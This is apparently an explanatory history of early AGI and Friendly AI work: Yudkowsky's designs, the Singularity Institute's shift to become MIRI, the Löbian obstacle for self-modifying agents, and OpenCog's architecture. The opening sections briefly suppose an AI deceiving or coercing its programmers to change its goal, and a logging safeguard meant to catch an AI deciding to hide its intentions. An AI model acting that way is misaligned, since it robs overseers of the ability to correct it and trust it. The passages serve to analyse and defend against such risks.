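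His solution was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. The AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about what Friendliness really is, just as a subgoal depends on a hypothesis about what will work. He called this "external reference semantics". When the programmers correct the description, they give the AI evidence that its hypothesis was wrong, so an AI that cares about real Friendliness has a reason to accept the correction. In the final version of the story, the AI also asks before it acts, because a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

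Yudkowsky recognised that an AI uncertain about its goals would also need a rule for revising its hypothesis about them. If the rule is that whatever the programmers type is correct, the AI's goal becomes getting them to type certain things, and it might deceive or coerce them to do so. He therefore wanted the AI to treat their words as fairly reliable evidence of what a sane programmer would want. This is sensible, but it requires the AI to understand people well, and the AI would need correction most while it was still too immature to do so.

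### What the Institute could have programmed

A competent programmer could have written the simpler parts of this design in 2002, such as the calculations of desirability, the updates on programmers' statements and the colour cluster that defines "red". Yudkowsky also specified a safeguard he called a flight recorder, which would log every input to the AI with exact timing. Investigators could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and look for the point where it decided to hide its intentions. He expected only very large, well-funded projects to be able to afford one.

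The goal system works only if the AI can predict which actions lead to Friendliness, and that ability had to come from the five levels. The design lacked detail at the concept level, where the only method Yudkowsky spelled out was clustering on a single feature. He wanted a way of storing concepts that would let the AI recognise and imagine things, combine concepts, and learn new ones with a realistic amount of computing. He thought meeting all these requirements at once would be far harder than meeting any one.

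Yudkowsky called his account "descriptive rather than constructive". He intended to start building the AI as soon as the Institute found the money. There is no record of a working program based on either document.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he no longer considered LOGI's theory useful for building an AI from scratch, although he still thought it a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. He had given up on the design before the book containing it was published.

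### LOGI and large neural networks

Large neural networks have since tested the argument about simple principles. A language model starts out as many copies of a few simple components, which a programmer can describe in a few hundred lines of code. Training adjusts its billions of numbers so that it predicts text more accurately, and further training rewards good answers. Although nobody designs separate subsystems for concepts or deliberation, these models write software, solve difficult mathematical problems, and can easily explain why the two Fibonacci programs give the same results. Image generators, trained in a similarly general way, can draw red lemons and triangular light bulbs.

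This counts heavily against the view that general methods could not lead to general intelligence. Yudkowsky had accepted that a neural network could learn any problem that was smooth enough for the computing power available. He did not foresee how many problems would qualify once researchers had far more computing power and data.

A defender of LOGI could reply that only the training method is simple, and that the trained network is full of complex structure. In networks trained on images, researchers have found units that detect edges, which feed units that detect curves, which feed units that detect wheels or dogs' heads. These are much like the layered features that Yudkowsky placed in his sensory modalities. Language models also develop specialised parts, such as components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

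The reply is partly fair. Yudkowsky was probably right that intelligence needs many interacting parts, and he had always wanted the AI to learn its concepts for itself. But he expected programmers to design the senses and most of the learning machinery by hand, whereas the networks acquired much of the equivalent structure through training. LOGI is therefore better as a description of what a mind contains than as a plan for building one, and Yudkowsky had already reached a similar conclusion.

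## How the Singularity Institute moved from building AI to mathematical research

In April 2001, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* included the Singularity Institute's description of its long-term purpose, which was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI. Twelve years later, the Singularity Institute held a party in San Francisco to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. It had not begun to write the seed AI. The change began with Yudkowsky's view of what such an AI would do.

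### A change of mind about goals

As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to become moral by itself, because a clever enough mind would discover what was right and do it. His first design for an AI's goals, from about 1997, therefore gave it no fixed aim. The AI would search for whatever was truly worth doing, and meanwhile collect resources useful for almost any aim, such as computers and energy.

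By the time Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, he had dropped that trust, but he still treated friendliness partly as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled reasoning that a programmer who knew one design was friendly, and did not know this about another, should choose the first just to be sure. He was not yet convinced that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

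By his own account, an unfinished science-fiction story changed his mind. In it, a physical effect forced a particular outcome, although the effect was neither intelligent nor a product of evolution. Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. This third example led him to the more general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI that works as an optimization process needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function that gives each outcome a value. The model can be excellent whatever the values are. Greater intelligence makes the AI better at reaching its goals but gives it no reason to replace them with human ones.

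He then looked again at the 1997 design. An AI that never found an ultimate aim would never stop collecting resources, and he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and left behind "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

One reader objected that a mind need not maximize any single quantity, and that it would be rash to commit to building one that did. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximizers but kept his conclusion. The objection limits the argument, since an AI without one overriding goal might be less extreme, but his earlier view still fails because greater intelligence alone would not make such an AI kind either.

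A second essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), dates the practical decision to late 2002. Yudkowsky realised that he had to say "I'm not ready to write code". He thought anyone in the AGI field who said this would lose nearly all their standing. People respected a researcher who had a program, or who lacked only the money to write one, but they had no category for someone who wanted to build an AGI and was still working out what he needed to know. He had previously argued that careful projects must hurry, or careless ones would finish first. He now thought that even the most careful project would not save anyone if its design was wrong.

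Both essays describe events from six years earlier, and Yudkowsky admitted he was unsure of their order and even the year. Documents from the time show a slower change than the essays do. In April 2002 he still planned to start building as soon as the Institute found the money, and a year later he was appealing for programmers. By May 2004, the Institute's official policy was to wait.

### The team that never formed

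Tyler Emerson, the Institute's new executive director, described that policy in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). He wrote that the Institute still intended to produce the world's first AGI, and that its design, which had grown out of LOGI, was "close to completion". But the Institute would not begin any project that might endanger humanity's existence until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone, and the theory of friendliness still needed a great deal of work.

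The same bulletin reported two confirmed members of the development team, one of them Yudkowsky. It listed about $9,000 in donations for March and April and asked donors to help raise up to $20,000 to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. The Institute wanted recruits who knew both software engineering and cognitive science, shared its beliefs about the Singularity, and were the best available. Few people can have met all these requirements, and the Institute had little money to pay them.

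Also in May 2004, Yudkowsky wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", about what a friendly AI should try to do. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew this, so a helper who cares what he wants should give him box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to all humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

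This gave the AI a target that did not depend on its programmers' opinions. But it set back the work of writing a program, because the AI would have to predict how billions of people would change their minds, and Yudkowsky had no method for doing that. Each time he improved his account of friendliness, the Institute had more to solve before it could start building the AI.

### Rationality writing and recruitment

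In 2003 Yudkowsky had proposed a book on rationality as a way to attract programmers. It became a long series of blog essays, which he first published on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used the essays to launch his own website, LessWrong, and he finished the series that April. Timelines quotes the Institute's description of the site as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many of the Institute's Visiting Fellows had discovered it through LessWrong.

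The essays therefore recruited people, though not for the job Yudkowsky had advertised in 2003. The Singularity Institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) offered work on books, websites, academic papers, decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The phrase implies that the Institute now considered some AI research too dangerous to pursue. Essays about probability and good reasoning also probably attracted more people who enjoyed those subjects than people who had built large software systems.

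By April 2011, the Singularity Institute planned to develop a mathematical theory of general intelligence first and leave most system design to a second phase (*Research Areas*, 2011). An Institute strategic plan from the same year proposed hiring researchers to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI and finding supporters through LessWrong.

The purpose that the Institute gave in its tax filings, as collected by Timelines, changed in the same direction:

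| Years | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster research and a research community |
| 2010–2012 | To develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", foster research, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
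| 2013–2015 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice, and by building such an AI "as necessary" |

The 2007 version of the statement still put developing an AI first, three years after Emerson had announced that the Institute would wait. The Institute soon helped fund Goertzel's OpenCog project, while Yudkowsky himself held back from building. The Institute added the word "theory" to the statement in 2010, when Goertzel stepped down as director of research. The 2013 version no longer implied that the Institute would create the AI itself. Short legal descriptions are weak evidence of what anyone believed in a given month, but all three revisions moved away from building.

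### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 the Institute received its most detailed outside assessment, written by Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had built a superhuman AI and had a formal argument that it was friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the AI on. A proof can be correct while its definition of safety is wrong, which has happened repeatedly in cryptography. The AI might also have good goals but false beliefs about the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this plan allowed no experiments before the decisive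 one. His argument was a direct objection to the 2004 policy of waiting for a proof and then building.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A route planner such as Google Maps is a tool: it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. He argued that a general AI that worked as a tool would have no wishes of its own and no reason to deceive anybody. It might also help its users solve the problem of friendliness, which would make the Institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

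Yudkowsky replied in June that a route planner is safe because people already know what matters in a route and can see it on a map. A general planner would have to choose among a vast number of plans, each with countless effects, and select which effects to show. To warn its user that a plan to cure a disease would also do something terrible, the program would need much of the knowledge of human values that Karnofsky hoped to do without. This is a good answer to the claim that tools eliminate the problem, but a weaker one to the claim that they reduce the danger.

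Later events supported part of each side's case. Companies first sold language models that only answered questions, so powerful general AI could begin as a tool. They soon let the models run programs and act on the internet, much as people had warned Karnofsky that competition would force them to. He had answered that a developer greedy enough to ignore ordinary caution would also ignore a theory of friendliness.

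Karnofsky's other complaint was that the Institute had several features of an ineffective organisation. GiveWell had already remarked in a February 2011 interview (Open Philanthropy, 2011) that impressive people spoke at the Institute's conferences but few explicitly endorsed its mission. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. Its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, recalled in the *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) spending over a hundred hours as an intern helping to write its first strategic plan, eleven years after its founding. Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's draft and largely agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained.

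The turn to mathematics was already in the Institute's plans a year before Karnofsky's critique, so he did not cause it. The Institute had also not given up on building AI. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that working towards hosting a development team was still a key part of the strategy, though he did not think this was obviously the right course. The critique probably gave him another reason to produce technical work that outsiders could judge.

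### The relaunch of 2013

The Institute held its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection from 11 to 18 November 2012. One problem on its agenda came from a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski that no consistent mathematical language can define truth for all its own sentences. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can come extremely close to doing so if it assigns probabilities to its sentences instead of labeling each one true or false.

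In December 2012 the Singularity Institute announced the sale of its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The relaunch party took place during the second workshop, and about 50 people attended (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Greetings from The Executive Director*). Yudkowsky and 11 visiting researchers took part in the workshop, and MIRI held four more before the end of the year.

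### The Löbian obstacle

The idea of a seed AI raised the problem that best shows what this mathematics was for. If an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, how can it know that the next version will pursue the same goal? Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this question in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called the agents "tiling" because each approves a successor much like itself, forming a repeating pattern like tiles.

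A hypothetical agent has to keep a greenhouse above freezing. It reasons in a formal system T, which consists of axioms that include basic arithmetic and rules for deriving further statements. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe for the greenhouse.

It then considers handing over to a faster agent with the same system T and the same rule. It cannot work out every action the successor will take, because then it would have to do all the successor's thinking itself. It has to argue in general terms:

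1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The second line looks harmless, and the agent relies on T for everything else it does. But it can't prove that line in T, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

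If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. The proof uses a standard technique in logic to construct a self-referential sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P". It then assumes that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, it also proves □S → P, because S means exactly that.
2. If T proves S, it can check the proof, so it also proves □S.
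3. Putting these together, if T proves S, it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
4. By assumption, T proves □P → P. It therefore proves □S → P.
5. But □S → P is what S means, so T has now proved S. By step 2 it proves □S, and from this and step 4 it proves P.

In the greenhouse example, let P be "switching off the heating on a frosty night is safe". To trust its successor in general, the agent needs T to prove that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove P itself, and the agent would conclude that it may switch off the heating. If T could prove the same conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so a consistent system of this kind cannot establish that everything it proves is true.

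The obstacle lies in the agent's own rules of reasoning, so more information about the successor would not help, even if the agent had read every line of the new program and found no mistakes. The same obstacle stops the agent from relying on proofs that it will find tomorrow.

One way out is to use a weaker successor. If T₁ is the system T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, an agent that reasons in T₁ can approve one that reasons in T₀. By adding such axioms a hundred times, programmers could build an agent able to approve a hundred generations of successors, each with weaker mathematics than the last. The final one could not approve any successor this way. This is the reverse of what a seed AI needs, since the AI would be able to prove less after every improvement in speed or design.

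### What *Tiling Agents* solved and left open

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the obstacle is avoidable. In one method, which they credited to Benja Fallenstein, the agent proves that its goal will hold for κ more steps, where κ is an unspecified whole number. After the agent uses one step to build its successor, κ − 1 remain. Because κ has no fixed value, both agents can use the same formal system, so the mathematics no longer weakens from one generation to the next.

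Herreshoff found another method, which uses an endless series of systems, each of which accepts the next one's proofs. A technical condition keeps the series consistent. But in a short note that year, Yudkowsky described how trust of this kind can go wrong. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to eventually press a button. On Monday it considers leaving the job to Tuesday's agent, which will act only if it has a proof that someone will press the button. Monday's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that someone will press the button and does nothing. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on forever, so no one ever presses the button even though every agent has a proof that someone will.

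The larger gap was in handling uncertainty. An AI in the real world could hardly ever prove that an action was safe, so it would have to act on probabilities. The paper offered only what its authors called a very crude extension to that case, and left open what rule an uncertain self-modifying agent should follow. It also assumed that the agent already had the right goal, so even a complete solution would have preserved a bad goal if the agent had started with one.

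MIRI's researchers thought that if they could not explain how even an idealised reasoner could trust its successor, they did not understand self-improvement well enough to make it safe. This argument does not assume that a real AI would work by proving theorems. It justifies studying the problem, but gives little reason to expect that the solution would carry over to an AI built in another way. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who handled grants on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, set out the case for MIRI's approach and said he found others more promising, such as training AI to reason by learning from people.

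MIRI's strongest result on uncertainty was *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it has no good way to describe a 10% confidence that the trillionth digit of pi is 7. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market where many simple computer programs trade contracts, each of which pays $1 if a particular mathematical statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities become consistent in the long run and often settle on the truth well before a proof appears. The algorithm also comes to treat its own later judgements as reliable. This eased part of the difficulty in the Löbian work, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical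 use, and the paper gave no rule for choosing actions. A very positive review by a machine-learning researcher nevertheless helped persuade Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, to give MIRI $3.75 million in 2017.

### From a second attempt at building to public warning

MIRI also tried to work closer to real systems. In July 2016 it announced a research programme on machine learning, but it largely set this aside a year later, after two of the researchers left and a third took leave. In 2017 it started a more ambitious effort to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and control more easily than neural networks. This work involved a lot of programming, and MIRI again looked for exceptional engineers. It kept most of the results secret, partly because it feared they might speed up dangerous AI.

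Secrecy made the work hard for outsiders to assess. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120, down from about $2.5 million two years earlier, and MIRI listed secrecy among several likely reasons. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, reported that the research begun in 2017 had progressed slowly and that MIRI needed to change its strategy.

The institute did not find another technical programme of similar size. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and the shutdown of large computing clusters.

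MIRI reorganised itself around this message. It started a small team on the technical side of AI regulation in early 2024, and in May it announced that its communications would aim to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development. The following month, Garrabrant and the rest of the group working on the mathematical foundations of agents left to continue their work independently. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue for an international ban.

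MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax filing for 2024, opens with the statement of purpose MIRI adopted in 2013. By 2024, MIRI pursued that purpose mainly by trying to stop other people from creating smarter-than-human AI. It spent $6.5 million that year and took in $1.5 million. After liabilities it had about $15 million left, enough to cover the same shortfall for roughly three more years.

### Discovery or inability

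Yudkowsky explained the shift as a discovery about safety. Its central point, that greater ability does not by itself give an AI good goals, has held up, and the companies that build language models work hard to train them to behave well. He also reached his conclusion before it was popular, when others in the field expected him to produce code.

The Institute's circumstances suggest another explanation. Its design had no workable way to learn concepts, its programming language had failed, and its development team had two people. It could not have built an AGI in 2004, whatever it believed about the danger, and it gave up very little by stopping because it had no program to abandon. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay ridiculed the idea that only self-restraint kept the Institute from writing code, and was right on this narrow point.

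MIRI's later history indicates that Yudkowsky's fear of AI was sincere and that MIRI was also unable to build it. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI had millions of dollars, experienced programmers and an approach of its own choosing, but it still made slow progress, which suggests that caution was never the only thing holding it back. If inability had been the only obstacle, MIRI could have joined the rush into neural networks once they worked. Instead, it kept its results secret and then campaigned against AI development.

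Neither explanation shows that mathematics was the right next step. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised this problem in 2008 in reply to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anyone trying to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important, and would finish after another team had already built a powerful AGI. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that building AGI first is worthless without a plan that leads to a good outcome. Nesov was right about what a safe project would need, but Legg's forecast was better. While MIRI studied agents that check proofs about their successors, DeepMind and its competitors trained large neural networks, which worked without a solution to the Löbian obstacle.

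## How the Novamente and OpenCog design works

Shane Legg complained in 2008 that nobody could solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design. Ben Goertzel, then the Singularity Institute's director of research, already had a detailed one. Programmers at his company Novamente had built parts of it, and according to *OpenCog*, an early article on the open-source project of the same name, the company donated much of the project's first code.

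OpenCog is a software framework. The design Goertzel wanted to run on it has had several names, and in *CogPrime Overview* (2012) he called it CogPrime. He thought a moderate-sized team could complete it over a number of years and then teach it to reach human-level intelligence. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the rewritten system, still treats CogPrime as the project's default design.

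### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel believed that existing technology was enough for human-level AI, but that researchers had not yet combined their methods correctly. He wanted to connect a logical reasoner, a program that writes other programs, and several other methods to one memory, so that when one method stopped making progress, another could take over part of the problem. He called this cognitive synergy and considered it the main thing missing from AI.

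In one of his examples, a robot in a preschool has to predict whether Bob, a new playmate, will visit regularly. It first reasons from the facts it has but reaches no confident answer. It then lists the people who became regular visitors and those who did not, and searches for a small program that separates the two groups. It might find that older men in ties seldom come back. Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, so the rule does not quite fit him. The reasoner can extend the rule, because tuxedos and ties are both formal dress, and conclude that Bob probably won't return. If the search failed, the robot could form a new concept or run a simulation.

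Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel compared the parts of a mind to the organs of a body. Yudkowsky wanted to design most of the parts from scratch, whereas Goertzel adapted families of methods that AI researchers had studied for decades. His programmers could therefore start building at once. However, different research communities had developed these methods for different purposes, and Goertzel recognised that getting them to work closely together would be difficult.

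### The Atomspace

The shared memory is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links, which OpenCog's developers call Atoms. A node can stand for an object, a concept, a number or a procedure. A link can join more than two nodes and can point to other links, so the memory can hold statements about statements. In one of Goertzel's examples, a link represents the statement that Goertzel is incompetent, and a second link limits that statement to the context of golf.

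In simplified notation, two Atoms in a virtual dog's memory might look like this:

```
InheritanceLink  <strength 0.95, confidence 0.90>
    ball
    toy

PredictiveImplicationLink, 5 seconds  <strength 0.80, confidence 0.40>
    dog drops ball at owner's feet
    owner praises dog
```

The first link means that balls are toys. The second means that praise usually follows within five seconds when the dog returns a ball.

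The two numbers form the truth value. Strength is an estimated probability, and confidence reflects the amount of evidence for it. If the dog has tried a trick only once and the owner praised it, the strength could be close to 1 but the confidence would be low. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts would raise the confidence.

Each Atom also has an attention value made up of two numbers. Short-term importance determines how much processing the Atom should receive now. Long-term importance determines whether it is worth keeping in memory.

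A concept such as "cat" exists in the Atomspace in two forms. Its key is a small group of definite statements and strong associations, and its map is a much larger web of weak associations. Activating the key usually activates the map. If the system lost the key, it could probably reconstruct something similar from the map. Goertzel hoped that this arrangement would combine the precision of logic with the resilience of a neural network, but he offered it as a conjecture.

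Outside the Atomspace, the design uses short programs for skills, a physics simulator for remembered or imagined events, and separate neural networks for some sensory data.

### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the reasoner. It takes statements with truth values and produces new statements, or better truth values for old ones. It can work forwards from existing statements or backwards from a question. Goertzel and his colleagues started from some ideas in Wang's NARS but wanted a system compatible with probability theory.

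Deduction goes from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C". Suppose a virtual dog wants to know whether it can carry the objects that Bob throws. Let A be the objects Bob throws, B be balls, and C be objects small enough to carry. The dog has these estimates:

- 80% of the objects Bob throws are balls: P(B|A) = 0.8.
- 90% of balls are small enough: P(C|B) = 0.9.
- 20% of all objects are balls: P(B) = 0.2.
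- 30% of all objects are small enough: P(C) = 0.3.

Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives PLN's standard formula for this case:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

It is easier to follow with actual objects. Imagine a world that contains 1,000 of them, 100 of which Bob throws.

1. There are 200 balls, and 180 of them are small enough to carry.
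2. Altogether 300 objects are small enough, so 120 of the 800 other objects must be. That is 15%.
3. Bob throws 80 balls. At 90%, 72 of them are small enough.
4. He throws 20 other objects. At 15%, 3 of them are small enough.
5. The total is 75 out of 100.

The formula gives the same result:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

Steps 3 and 4 assume that the balls Bob throws are typical balls and that the other things he throws are typical too. In other words, A and C are independent both within B and outside it. PLN gives 0.75 even when this assumption fails. For example, the world contains 20 balls that are too big for the dog. If Bob likes large balls and throws all 20, only 60 of his 80 balls are small enough, and the correct answer is about 0.63. If Bob throws only ten objects, the four estimates are consistent with the dog being able to carry all of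 them or none.

Such connections between properties are common, since people usually have reasons for choosing the things they throw, buy or eat. Goertzel acknowledges that the assumption is crude and notes that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. PLN also has an alternative formula, which treats concepts as circles or spheres in a space of features and gives 0.72 for this example. He calls that assumption crude too.

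Another difficulty is that the estimates for B and C depend on context. Cats are more common than hydrogen atoms in everyday conversation, but not in astrophysics. An AI would have to infer most of these background figures, and any errors would affect its later conclusions.

Confidence also falls over long chains of reasoning. When the background figures are very uncertain, Goertzel uses a simplified version of PLN that multiplies the confidences of the premises. Ten premises with a confidence of 0.9 each would support a conclusion with a confidence of only 0.35.

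### MOSES

MOSES, short for Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search, writes small programs. It takes a way of scoring programs, often a table of examples with the right answers, and returns the program that scores best. In the preschool example, MOSES would receive the two lists of visitors and produce the rule about older men in ties.

MOSES resembles genetic programming, in which a computer starts with a population of programs, changes them at random, exchanges pieces between them and keeps the better ones. Such programs tend to become long and repetitive, so MOSES rewrites each one in a standard short form. For example, it reduces both "not (not tie)" and "tie and tie" to "tie", so it does not treat them as different programs.

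The *Durkheim Project*, which looked for signs of suicide risk in the medical notes of US veterans, used MOSES to build its models. *Durkheim Project Data Analysis Report* (2013) describes a search with two nested loops:

1. The outer loop creates a program with adjustable parts, known as knobs. One knob might add "wears a tie" to a rule, add "does not wear a tie", or leave ties out.
2. The inner loop looks for good settings. It makes small improvements and combines parts of successful programs.
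3. When the inner loop finds no further improvement, the outer loop creates a different program, usually a more complex one, and the search starts again.

Even ten knobs with three settings each allow 59,049 programs. The Durkheim data had several thousand features, so MOSES limited each new program to the features most likely to improve it. MOSES can also run several populations of programs at once. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) calls these populations demes and describes how MOSES removes the weak ones and copies the strong ones.

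### Economic attention allocation

A large Atomspace contains far more Atoms than the other methods can examine. Economic attention allocation, or ECAN (from "Economic Attention Networks"), determines which Atoms those methods should try first. It calculates new importance values from the current ones, the associations between Atoms, and signals about which Atoms have been useful.

ECAN models importance as a currency. Atoms receive importance as "wages" when they help to achieve a goal and give some up as "rent" for their place in the system's attention. They also pass some to associated Atoms. If "fetch" has 30 units to pass on and its link to "ball" is twice as strong as its link to "owner", a simple version would give 20 units to "ball" and 10 to "owner". The Atoms with the highest short-term importance form the attentional focus, and PLN gives them priority when choosing its next premises.

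PLN also influences ECAN. When PLN reaches a useful or surprising conclusion, it can raise the importance of the Atoms involved, and ECAN spreads some of that importance to related Atoms. This two-way influence is the simplest example of cognitive synergy in the design, and the one OpenCog's developers tested most directly.

### A virtual dog learns to fetch

Goertzel summarised much of the system's goal-directed behaviour in one formula:

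Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

It means that in a certain context, carrying out a certain procedure will probably achieve a certain goal. In his example, the context is that a ball or stick is nearby and the owner says "fetch". The goal is to please the owner. The dog has to find the procedure, and the complete loop might run like this:

1. The virtual world supplies the ball's position and the owner's command, and the software stores them as Atoms.
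2. The goal of pleasing the owner has high short-term importance. ECAN spreads some of it to the ball, the owner and memories of earlier games.
3. PLN looks for a procedure that has pleased the owner in a similar situation. It finds none with a good truth value.
4. The owner demonstrates fetching. MOSES generates candidate programs and scores them by how closely they match the demonstration. An early one walks to the ball and stops. A later one walks to the ball, picks it up, returns and drops it.
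5. The dog tries the best candidates. Praise and criticism change their scores.
6. The software stores the successful program with a truth value. If it worked in eight out of ten attempts, its strength might be about 0.8.
7. The owner throws a stick. PLN uses the similarity between sticks and balls to estimate that the same procedure will work again.

Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2008) described the teaching method behind steps 4 and 5 and applied it to artificial animals in the virtual world Second Life. The teacher could also correct a procedure while the animal was carrying it out. Another version of the software, described in *Embodied NLP*, answered simple English questions about what the animal could perceive.

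These were working programs, but Goertzel wrote that the dogs of 2007–08 were not closely comparable in intelligence to real dogs. The full loop above is how the design should work, and the early dogs mainly provide evidence of learning by imitation and reward.

Goertzel expected an advanced CogPrime system to improve its own code as well. It could replace programs with faster equivalents and use automated theorem-proving to design better algorithms. Once it reached human level, people could teach it computer science and mathematics until it understood its own design, and he thought radical self-modification could follow fairly soon. Like Yudkowsky's argument in LOGI, his did not show that each improvement would make enough further improvements possible.

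OpenCog's software also made self-modification harder than the design implied. Goertzel explained in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) that the developers ran some of its thinking processes outside the Atomspace, mainly for speed and convenience. An AI could inspect knowledge in the Atomspace more easily than ordinary program code outside it. He suggested a later version could translate the whole system into Atoms.

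### Where the design strains

The number of possible inference chains grows very quickly with their length. If PLN has 20 plausible steps to choose from at each stage, there are 64 million possible chains of six steps. Goertzel wrote that complex reasoning would need "really, really clever pruning heuristics", and he relied on cognitive synergy to supply them. ECAN could identify important Atoms for PLN to use, and MOSES could find patterns that help PLN choose a line of reasoning.

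But MOSES has to search an enormous number of programs, and Goertzel wanted PLN to help narrow that search. ECAN does little more than spread activation unless it gets information from the other methods about what has been useful. Each method therefore depends on others that have serious limitations of their own. Moving a problem between methods can work when the problem is hard in one form but easy in another, as with Bob's tuxedo, but it only uses up time when the problem is hard in every form.

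The parts also need a lot of adjustment. In experiments with PLN and ECAN published in 2016, OpenCog's developers found that the default attentional focus sometimes grew too large and filled with irrelevant Atoms, so they limited it to 30. They also had to change how the system balanced rent and wages, because importance values were behaving erratically. They chose their formula for measuring surprise because it worked in practice, and left a better justification for later research.

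People also choose some settings when they train a neural network, but the training automatically adjusts most of the network's numbers to reduce one measure of error. CogPrime had no comparable measure for all its methods together, so its developers would have to find out by experiment whether a change that improved PLN made ECAN worse.

Perception is an even larger gap. A virtual world can supply an object's identity and position directly, whereas a robot's camera produces hundreds of thousands of unlabelled numbers for each picture. Digital Trends reported that virtual worlds let developers such as Novamente avoid the problem of artificial vision.

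Goertzel doubted that MOSES and CogPrime's general pattern-finding methods could handle large amounts of raw sensory data in real time. He proposed connecting the Atomspace to a deep-learning system called DeSTIN, which would turn images and other signals into useful patterns. The two systems would need to exchange information constantly, because knowledge about a scene can help a robot recognise an object in it. His group's experiments with a Nao robot in 2009–10 used a much simpler connection. Until the developers solved this problem, people or virtual worlds had to supply many of the symbols the rest of the design needed.

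### What the developers measured

Goertzel reported considerable evidence that MOSES worked much better than ordinary genetic programming on suitable problems, though he wanted more tests on difficult ones. *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017), which applied MOSES to geographical data, also states that it usually performs better. These comparisons concern MOSES as a separate tool, so they don't show that it helps PLN or makes a system more generally intelligent.

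In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014) tested PLN on a small standard problem, which is to estimate each person's chance of cancer from facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom. They compared PLN's answers with published results from Markov logic, another method that combines logic and probability.

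| Person | PLN | Markov logic |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

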